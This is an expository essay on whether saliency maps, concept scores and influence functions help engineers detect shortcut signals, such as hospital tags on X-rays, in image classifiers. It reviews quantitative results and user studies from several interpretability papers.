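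TCAV can only test concepts that the user supplies, so it should be at its best when the user has a suspicion. Recent evidence on it is discouraging but indirect. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, put a coloured block, with one colour per class, into a fraction $s$ of the training images. They trained a separate classifier $b_s$ for each rate from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and measured its reliance on the block by the accuracy gap

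$$\Delta(s) = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(b_s) - \text{acc}_s(b_s).$$

The first term is the accuracy on images without blocks, and the second is the accuracy on images where blocks appear as often as in training. The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier comes to rely on the block.

They did not ask TCAV about the block itself. They computed scores for ordinary concepts, such as "blond hair", using 26 concepts for a dataset of faces and 103 for a dataset of everyday scenes. A classifier that depends more on the block should depend less on these concepts, so the average size of the concept scores should fall together with $\Delta(s)$, giving a positive correlation. For TCAV the correlation was 0.27 on faces ($p = 0.42$) and −0.42 on scenes ($p = 0.20$). Neither differs significantly from zero, and the second has the wrong sign. (The appendix mentions four shortcut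 rates in one place and eleven in another, but the p-values fit eleven.)

So the TCAV scores did not reflect the real concepts' declining influence. This may be partly because a standard TCAV score ignores the size of a concept's effect. The experiment doesn't show whether TCAV would have detected the block if someone had supplied example images of it, as the engineer would for her tags.

The method that Tokas and colleagues propose had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. It is a counterfactual test that automatically finds images showing a concept and covers the part of each image where the concept appears, then measures how far the predicted probability falls.

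*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its method searches for edits that change the prediction. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the shortcut-free inputs in the evaluation. A looser threshold raised the share of text shortcuts flagged to 81.0%, but caused false alarms on 4.4% of inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The method also located the image shortcuts far better than the attribution methods did. On chest X-rays, its overlap with the planted mark was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best input-level method reached 0.15.

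### Why not just remove the signal?

These results point to a problem with using explanations to confirm a suspicion. Before Sun and colleagues could grade an explanation, they needed to know whether the tag affected the prediction for that X-ray, so they compared the predictions with and without the tag. They therefore already knew whether the tag mattered before they computed a saliency map that was supposed to show this.

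The engineer can do the same by painting over the tag on a hundred tagged X-rays, pasting it onto a hundred untagged ones, and counting how many predictions change. This takes a few hundred runs of the network and measures what she cares about, which is how often the tag changes a prediction. With a saliency map, she would still have to judge whether a bright patch means that the prediction would have been different without the tag.

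Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this last step can be unsafe. Their result covers integrated gradients, SHAP and any other method that is both complete and linear. (Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.)

Two functions of one variable show the problem. Take the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and compare it with $g(x) = |x - 1|$. Use the baseline 0 and explain both functions at $x = 2$. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score:

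$$f(2) - f(0) = 1, \qquad g(2) - g(0) = 0.$$

The feature gets full credit in $f$, although moving $x$ slightly from 2 doesn't change the output. It gets no credit in $g$, although any small move does change the output. The score correctly measures the difference from the baseline, but it doesn't show how the output changes near the input.

The theorem generalises this. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting that a model depends on a feature near the input when it does, and specificity the chance of clearing the model when it doesn't, both taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that looks only at the scores of a complete and linear method,

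$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further from it, and ordinary neural networks meet this requirement.

When Bilodeau and colleagues tried the task on eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, which suggests that the problem is not limited to the theorem's worst case. On the three image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were no better. These experiments are weaker evidence about tags than they may seem, because the image task was to judge whether changing a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range affects the output more than usual, while removing a tag changes many pixels by a lot.

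The engineer could also avoid the mismatch by using the same X-ray with the tag painted out as the baseline for integrated gradients. Every pixel outside the tag is then identical in the two images and scores zero, and by completeness the scores of the tag's pixels add up to exactly the change in output when the tag is removed. This explanation is correct, but the engineer could get the same total from the counterfactual test, which takes two runs of the network.

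Bilodeau and colleagues also work out what testing the model directly would cost if the user knew which feature to vary but not which values of it matter. Suppose that the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$ of the input, and that its slope is never steeper than $L$. The narrowest possible bump of height $\varepsilon$ is then $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so a random value has a chance of at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing on it. After $n$ random values, the test has

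$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and never raises a false alarm. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five values are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten watermark pixels at once Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 evaluations. Someone who knows what the watermark looks like can skip the search and simply add or remove it.

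### What an explanation can still add

Counterfactual tests can also fail, for example when two signals are redundant. If a network can use either of two interchangeable tags, an engineer who knows about only one will remove it, see no change and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. Shapley values do better here because they give each tag half the credit.

Covering a tag leaves a patch that may itself affect the prediction. For each image, Tokas and colleagues choose from seven ways of filling the gap, including blur, noise and plain black, and use the one that best removes the concept. Their method can't handle concepts such as lighting, which have no location to cover.

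The same is true of many signals that matter in medicine. A network can learn to recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but nobody can paint over the patient's sex and leave the rest of the image unchanged. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution maps for such cases. One example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs. Of its training X-rays, 4,975 of the 5,000 with fluid came from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men, so the network could have classified 99.5% of them correctly from sex alone.

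The method works like this:

1. Train a reference network for the same task on data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated, and a third network to predict sex.
2. Compute attribution maps for all three networks on the same test images. Divide the images into a grid, rank the cells of each map by their average attribution, and take each cell's median rank over all the images.
3. Remove from the suspect network's ranks whatever the reference network's ranks can predict, which leaves the residuals $e_{\text{suspect}}$. Do the same for the sex network to get $e_{\text{sex}}$.
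4. Compute the correlation $\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{suspect}}, e_{\text{sex}})$.

A high $\rho$ means that the suspect network differs from the reference by favouring regions useful for recognising sex. For ResNet-50 networks, $\rho$ was about 0.9 on the chest X-rays and fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. Mapping each cell's contribution to $\rho$ also shows where the signal lies. The map was spread widely on the X-rays, but in a parallel experiment on photographs, where hair colour was correlated with gender, it was concentrated on areas such as the lower face.

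Achara and colleagues could tell that the networks had a problem without using the maps. They had a record of each patient's sex, so they could compare accuracy across the four combinations of sex and diagnosis, and the suspect networks did much worse on the worst of the four than the reference networks did. The maps added the signal's location. To test whether the location was useful, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the highlighted regions in the trained network. On the photographs, this raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 21% to 75% with a ResNet-50, whereas shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On the X-rays, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and with a different architecture it fell slightly. The location was most useful where the signal was concentrated in one place, and much less useful for diffuse signals, which are the hardest to cut out of an image.

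The method also requires aligned images, so that each grid cell covers the same anatomy, and a label for the suspected attribute on every training image. A hospital that had never recorded which scanner took each X-ray could not use the method to check whether a model relies on the scanner.

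## What do explanations show when the signal is hidden from the user?

Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2022 whether explanations help users who have not been warned about the signal, and concluded that the methods they tested are ineffective. They may well be right, but their scores are harder to interpret than they look, because two networks that both ignore the tag can also produce quite different explanations.

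### Three datasets and three signals

Besides the knee X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand X-rays (12,282 for training) show children at five stages from infancy to post-puberty, and the network has to predict the stage. They planted a signal in one class of each dataset, either a tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, the tag was the letters "MGH" and always went with pre-puberty.

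The researchers trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, with five random starting points for each condition, and used the spurious score to classify the trained models as spurious or normal. They then explained the models with four attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), TCAV, and influence functions.

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise scored below 0.00023 in their tests.

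Let $E_f(x)$ be the explanation of model $f$ on an image $x$ without the signal, and $x^{+c}$ the same image with the signal added. Let $G$ be the ideal map for a spurious model, which highlights the signal and nothing else. The measures are:

- The known-signal measure, $\text{sim}(E_{\text{spu}}(x^{+c}),\, G)$. It compares the spurious model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map, and a high score is good.
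- The cause-for-concern measure, $\text{sim}(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x))$. It compares the two models' maps of an untagged image. If the maps look alike, a user who sees only untagged images has no reason to become suspicious, so a high score is bad.
- The false-alarm measure, $\text{sim}(E_{\text{norm}}(x^{+c}),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x^{+c}))$. It compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model's map would make it look as if it relied on the tag.
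- A variant of the false-alarm measure, $\text{sim}(E_{\text{norm}}(x^{+c}),\, G)$, which compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a spurious model.

These are the average scores for the tag:

| Dataset | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
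| Hands | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands | False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Knees | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knees | False alarm, ideal map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
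| Dogs | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | False alarm, ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The known-signal scores, which Adebayo and colleagues take as evidence that attribution can reveal a visible tag, look less convincing next to the scores of the normal models. When compared with the ideal map on the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad's map scores 0.49 for a network that relies on the tag and 0.48 for one that ignores it. For the gradient on dogs, the network that ignores the tag scores higher (0.76 against 0.71). This may be partly because the ideal map is dark almost everywhere, so any mostly dark map will resemble it.

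Guided backpropagation has the best known-signal scores, but its false-alarm scores are also the highest in every dataset. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) offers an explanation. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not, even though the network had lost what it had learned. Such maps would highlight lettering for any network, much as Sun and colleagues found on chest X-rays.

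All four methods failed on the blurred background even when it was a known signal, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets. A user who suspected the blur and computed the right map would still have learned little from the map.

### Concepts and training examples

Saliency maps are pictures, so SSIM can compare them. TCAV produces a list of concept scores, which Adebayo and colleagues compared using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six anatomical regions marked by a radiologist, with 325 images per concept.

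When the planted signal was also tested as a concept, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms about the normal models. The anatomical concepts alone showed no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the signals. The scores may still have differed. If the test compared just one score per region, six numbers against six, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

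For influence functions, the measure was the fraction of top-ranked training images that belonged to the same class as the test image. A high fraction is usually reassuring, since we expect a well-trained network to learn about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. But the fraction went up when the network relied on the planted signal. This makes sense because a tagged test image will bring up tagged training images, which all belong to the aligned class. An engineer who checked the class labels would trust the defective network more. To see the problem, she would have to notice that the top-ranked images all carried tags. The ranking doesn't seem peculiar to influence functions, since its average rank correlations with two other ranking methods were 0.88 and 0.76 on 150 test images.

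### What the user has to choose first

Adebayo and colleagues trace these results to choices that the user makes before computing anything.

To make an attribution map, the user chooses an image and an output class. If the X-ray has no tag, the map has no lettering to highlight. Even if the network uses the tag's absence, integrated gradients can't mark the empty patch when it is black, because Adebayo and colleagues used a black baseline. The choice of class matters because each class has its own score. A tag can make the network predict Grade 2 by raising the Grade 2 score while leaving the Grade 3 score unchanged. A map of the Grade 3 score would then correctly show only the joint.

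TCAV separately tests each concept the user chooses, so a score for "wrist" doesn't measure the effect of the tag. TCAV also ignores the size of an effect, so the score for "worn joint" can stay the same even if the tag always overrides the joint.

With influence functions, the user chooses a test image, and a training example ranks high if it shifted parameters that matter to the prediction for that image. The parameters that respond to lettering probably matter little for an untagged Grade 3 X-ray, so there is no particular reason to expect the tagged training images near the top.

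The cause-for-concern measure covers only the case where the user inspects untagged images, as if a signal she doesn't know about were one she never sees. But the engineer's own dataset contains tagged X-rays. If a fifth of the X-rays in it were Grade 2, ten picked at random would all be untagged only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). She would probably open a tagged image fairly soon, and the measure can't predict whether she would notice anything odd about its map. That depends on people, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study.

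### Low similarity and seed variation

Even for untagged images, the cause-for-concern scores don't straightforwardly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods fail to indicate an unknown tag. They define a high score as failure, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which on their scale is weak similarity or barely above it. With these three methods, the spurious model's maps of untagged images looked different from the normal model's. Only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, gave similar maps for both models.

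So did these three methods succeed? That doesn't follow either. The two models differ in whether they rely on the tag, but they also went through separate training runs, and training is partly random. Networks start from random weights and usually see the images in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different networks and different maps. This is seed variation. To separate it from the effect of the tag, one needs the similarity between two normal models $f$ and $f'$ that differ only in their random seed:

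$$\text{baseline} = \text{sim}(E_{f}(x),\, E_{f'}(x)).$$

A cause-for-concern score of 0.35 would mean that relying on the tag had greatly changed the maps if the baseline were 0.9, but it would be no evidence about the tag if the baseline were also 0.35.

The paper doesn't give this baseline. Its appendix explains that each score is an average over five models with different seeds, and that the standard error is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. A small standard error means that the average is precise. It doesn't show how similar two normal models are to each other. (Some of the appendix tables include a quantity labelled "NISM-SISM" without defining it, but nothing suggests that it compares two normal models.)

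In 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table, the false-alarm score is higher than the cause-for-concern score, so the two networks' maps are more alike when the tag is present. This suggests that reliance on the tag is not the main reason the maps differ. If it were, they should differ most on tagged images, where only one network uses the tag. The lettering may attract attribution in both networks, but something other than the tag must account for much of the difference on untagged images.

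Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same kind of network twice with different seeds on chest X-rays without a planted signal, then compared the maps using SSIM. SmoothGrad's maps had an average similarity of 0.18 on a collapsed-lung dataset and 0.27 on a pneumonia dataset. The gradient and integrated gradients stayed below 0.5 on both. SmoothGrad's cause-for-concern scores of 0.33 to 0.41 are higher than its similarity between these two ordinary networks. The images and networks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they make it hard to treat a score of 0.33 as a sign of the tag.

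Arun and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps of their X-rays changed substantially when they randomised the network's weights, so the method is not equally insensitive to the network in every setting.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, went further and trained 30 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. For each image, they took the average map $\mu$ as the signal and the standard deviation of each pixel across the networks, $\sigma$, as the noise:

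$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}.$$

For ResNet-18 networks on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, this ratio was 0.59 for the gradient, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. It was 0.70 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for Grad-CAM, the only method whose ratio ever exceeded 1.

The ratio gives a rough idea of how similar the maps of two such networks are. The networks are independent, so the expected product of their maps is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, while the expected squared size of each map is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Their cosine similarity (1 for maps with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones) is therefore about

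$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2},$$

which is 0.26 for the gradient and 0.85 for Grad-CAM. An evaluator could not fix this by starting the spurious and the normal model from the same weights. When Woerl and colleagues did so with ordinary networks, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, because the random choices made during training matter as well.

The maps may still be correct. Woerl and colleagues point out that the networks may be using different features. One network might recognise a dog by its ears and another by its coat, and correct maps of the two would differ. But a user who has only one network and sees an odd map can't tell whether a shortcut or the random seed made it odd.

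The size of seed variation also depends on the task. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine heart diagnoses from electrocardiograms and tested 12 attribution methods on them. For most methods, maps from networks with different seeds had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, at 0.82, although it was the least consistent of the eight that Arun and colleagues tested. An evaluator therefore can't use a baseline from another dataset. Consistency also isn't always a merit. SmoothGrad's maps stayed somewhat similar even after Arends and colleagues randomised the whole network, so some of the agreement must come from the input.

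### Twelve ordinary networks as a baseline

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built seed variation into the score itself. They trained 12 reference networks, all ResNet-50s with the same settings and different seeds, on ImageNet. Let $s$ be the suspect network's explanation of an image, let $r_1, \dots, r_{12}$ be the reference networks' explanations of the same image, and let $d$ be a measure of how different two pictures look. The anomaly score is

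$$A = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i}\; d(s, r_i)}{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\; d(r_i, r_j)}.$$

The score divides the suspect's average distance from the references by the references' average distance from one another. A score near 1 means the suspect differs from ordinary networks about as much as they differ from one another. A suspect counts as detected if its average score over 50 random ImageNet photographs exceeds that of every reference network. This threshold is not very strict, since a thirteenth ordinary network would pass it by chance at least one time in 13.

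They tested 24 anomalous networks of seven kinds. Ten had unusual training throughout, for example on noisy images or on images altered to fool the network, and most of these had visibly lower accuracy. All the explanation methods detected nearly all of them. The other 14 behaved almost normally on most images and are closer to the engineer's case:

- Six had a backdoor, a trigger pattern that makes the network misclassify any image containing it.
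- Four relied on a spurious signal. During training, 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the images had the number of their class printed in the bottom right corner.
- Three had never seen one of the 1,000 classes.
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces.

The table shows how many of these networks each method detected. (A caricature is a synthetic image that exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in the original.)

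| Method | Backdoor (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing class (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The integrated gradients result in the second column is the best evidence here that a hidden signal can still affect an explanation. The 50 photographs had no printed numbers, yet the maps of all four spurious networks differed from the reference maps by more than seed variation. But nobody could have known beforehand to use integrated gradients, and the method missed five of the six backdoors, while caricatures detected all six.

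Every method scored zero for blurred faces and for missing classes. These results mostly held when Denain and Steinhardt replaced the network that computes the visual distance $d$, but guided backpropagation then detected one of the three networks with a missing class. With one of the replacements, the caricatures from a single layer also detected the network trained on blurred faces.

The zeros are less surprising given that the test used 50 random photographs. With 1,000 classes, these have only about a 5% chance of including one from the missing class. In a second test, called localisation, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the anomalous network behaves unusually, such as images with the trigger or the printed number. They then measured how often a random unusual image got a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5.

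For the network trained on blurred faces, the unusual images were photographs of people with harmonicas, where the blur had hidden much of the instrument. The four attribution methods scored between 0.76 and 0.87 on these images, although all four had failed to detect this network on random photographs. Integrated gradients scored at least 0.94 on all six backdoors, although it had detected only one of them from ordinary images. In both cases, the maps contained evidence of the anomaly mostly on images that a user wouldn't know to look at.

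Even with the right images, the explanations did not always reveal the anomaly. Grad-CAM scored between 0.53 and 0.55 for the printed number, which is close to guessing. Integrated gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 for three of the four networks that relied on the number, but only 0.42 for the one that had seen it on every training image. That network performed badly without the number, so its maps of unmarked images may have been as abnormal as its maps of marked ones. For the missing classes, most scores were near 0.5. Across all methods and anomalies, 54% of the scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

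Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so that failing a test would be stronger evidence than passing it. The reference networks differ only in their seeds, while real networks also differ in architecture and training settings. Half of the backdoored networks had the trigger in 30 to 50% of their training data. In the localisation test, somebody had already found the unusual images.

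A more basic problem with this approach is that the engineer needs normal networks to compare hers with. If she trained 12 reference networks on her own dataset, they would probably learn the same shortcut from the tags on the Grade 2 X-rays, and her defective network would then look normal. Another hospital's X-rays might lack the tag, but networks trained on them would also differ from hers in many other ways. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge this dependence on a reference set and suggest that future tests look for departures from a specification instead.

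### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo and colleagues replied directly to the 2022 paper, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective after all. Their two arguments concern the cause-for-concern measure and how much information the explanations contain.

For the first, they invented explanation methods whose quality they could control. The task was to tell hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. An "ideal" method always highlighted what the network was using, a "noisy" method added noise to the ideal map, and a "random" method produced only noise. The cause-for-concern scores were 0.991 for ideal maps, 0.993 for noisy ones and 0.996 for random ones. Random maps can't contain any information about the network, yet they scored almost the same as ideal maps.

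The value of 0.996 is hard to square with the near-zero SSIM that Adebayo and colleagues report for random images. A difference in scaling could produce both. SSIM contains a small constant that prevents division by zero, and its size depends on the range of pixel values $L$ that the software expects. For two unrelated noise images with the same average and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to roughly

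$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{C}{2\sigma^2 + C}, \qquad C = (0.03\,L)^2.$$

For noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\sigma^2 = 1/12$, and the score is 0.005 with $L = 1$ but 0.997 with $L = 255$, the usual range for stored images. If something like this happened, the 0.996 reflects a software setting more than the measure itself. The broader objection still holds, since an SSIM score means little without knowing what uninformative maps would score under the same settings.

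For the second argument, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. Its input is an explanation, and its output is a guess as to whether the explained model is spurious or normal. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image) and train 100 spurious and 100 normal models.
2. Compute explanations for 70 models of each kind, and train the classifier on them with the correct answers.
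3. Compute explanations for the remaining 30 models of each kind, on new images, and measure the classifier's accuracy.

This accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing gives 0.5, and the scale is the same for heatmaps, training examples and concepts, which SSIM and significance tests don't allow. The idea comes from information theory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

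$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate.

The method handles seed variation well. The models all have different random weights, and the classifier is tested on models outside its training set, so differences that come only from the seed don't help it classify them.

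The experiments covered integrated gradients, a training-point ranking method called TracIn and a concept-based method called CME on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy over all images. The second is the accuracy on images outside the aligned class that don't contain the signal, which are the least likely to help a user find it.

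| Dataset and signal | Heatmaps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

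The classifier identified spurious models from heatmaps with 72 to 100% accuracy. On 3dshapes it was almost never wrong, even on images unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about hidden shortcuts in a form that people can't perceive, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

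This result is good evidence against the claim that a shortcut leaves no trace in explanations of untagged images, but it helps the engineer much less. The classifier was trained on 70 models that relied on a square and 70 that did not, all correctly labelled, and then tested on other models, some of which relied on the same square. The labels didn't include the square's location, but they let the classifier learn how reliance on that square changes a heatmap. To build such a classifier for hospital tags, the engineer would have to train dozens of networks that rely on hospital tags. By then she would already know about the tags and could paint over them instead.

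It is also unclear what the classifier picked up. If the normal models never saw a square during training, the classifier could have detected a side effect of training on images with squares, whether or not the model relied on the squares. Using normal models that had seen the square equally often in every class would rule this out. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays, and results varied a lot even between the two collections.

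### Testing on an unseen type of signal

A stricter test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on a square or a stripe, then test it on models that rely on noise. Cardozo and colleagues already trained 200 models for each signal, so this would mainly require retraining the classifier. Holding out each signal in turn would give three such tests per dataset, and the hardest would be the transfer from local signals to noise over the whole image.

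If accuracy stayed high, all shortcuts would have some common effect on explanations. Somebody could then build a detector from planted signals and give it to an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut. If accuracy fell to 0.5, each signal would have its own trace, and finding a shortcut would require having seen others like it. The existing results are compatible with either outcome. However, Denain and Steinhardt found that integrated gradients detected printed numbers well and backdoors poorly, which is a reason to doubt that all shortcuts leave the same kind of trace.

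Such a test should also count missed shortcuts and false alarms separately rather than combine them in a single accuracy figure. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports both for a method that looks for recurring concepts in explanations of audio classifiers. Of five planted correlations, the classifiers learned four as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these and described the fourth too vaguely, as a continuous sound instead of wind. It raised no false alarms about models without a shortcut.

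A description like "wind" is also more useful than a classifier that only flags a network as spurious. If a detector flagged the knee network, the engineer could refuse to deploy it, but she would still have to find the tag before repairing the data.

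## What do people notice when they are not told what to look for?

The engineer can't compare her network's maps with those of a hundred other networks, so whether she finds the tag depends on what she notices in an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues studied this in a 2022 paper. They randomly assigned 200 participants to two groups and warned only one group about potential spurious signals.

The participants assessed a model that classifies dog breeds. Along with its predictions, they saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training examples. A control group saw only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. Some ratings were of a normal model and others of a spurious one. These are the medians:

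| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The tests compared each group's mean rating with that of the control group.

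Participants who had not been warned gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, if they saw any of the three kinds. The explanations made them more cautious, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the signal.

Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rated the spurious model as low as 2. This may be because TCAV gives each concept a name and a score, so someone who has heard about a tag can look up the score for "tag". With a SmoothGrad map, the same person has to judge whether the lettering is bright enough to matter. The warning alone did not lower the rating, since the warned control group still gave the spurious model a 4.

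### Caution or detection?

A lower rating for the spurious model is useful only if the normal model's rating stays higher. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants who had no warning rated the normal model one point higher than the spurious one. With influential examples, they gave both models a 3, so the examples seem to have made them doubt any model.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and counted this one among those in which the maps helped people detect a bias. Adebayo and colleagues judge success differently and consider the result a failure because the participants didn't reject the model. A median of 3 might not stop a hospital from using the knee network, but it might be enough to make the engineer check it again.

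One point is a small difference, though. The warned control group gave the spurious model a 4 and the normal model a 3. No explanation can have caused this reversal, so chance or some difference in the predictions must be able to move a median by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of participants behind each median. If each person saw one type of explanation and rated both models, it was about 25. A 95% confidence interval for the median of 25 ratings runs from the 8th to the 18th lowest. If eight of the 25 people answered 4 or higher, an observed median of 3 would be compatible with a true median of 4. The significance tests use more of the rating information than the medians do, and they support a real drop for unwarned participants with all three explanations.

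The participants were 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 people with major familiarity with the field, 47 with limited familiarity and 52 with none. The medians pool all of them, so they don't show whether a professional like the engineer would do better. Her task is harder, though, because reading a knee X-ray takes training, while most people know what a dog looks like.

A rating also doesn't show what a participant noticed. Someone might answer 3 because of the tag, or because a SmoothGrad map looked like noise. We could distinguish these cases from the participants' reasons, but the paper reports only the ratings.

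An earlier study suggests that the distinction matters. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people whether they would recommend selling dog classifiers that had various defects. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) lists the reasons they could choose from, including wrong breed predictions and explanations that didn't highlight the expected part of the image. According to a referee's report for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the participants relied mainly on wrong predictions and much less on unexpected explanations. Relying on wrong predictions would not help the engineer, because the tag causes no errors in her test set.

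### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that people can discover a shortcut comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. They looked at ten of the classifier's predictions and said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

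This change is too large to be due to chance. Only two students did not mention snow at the end, so at most two dropped the idea and at least 13 picked it up.

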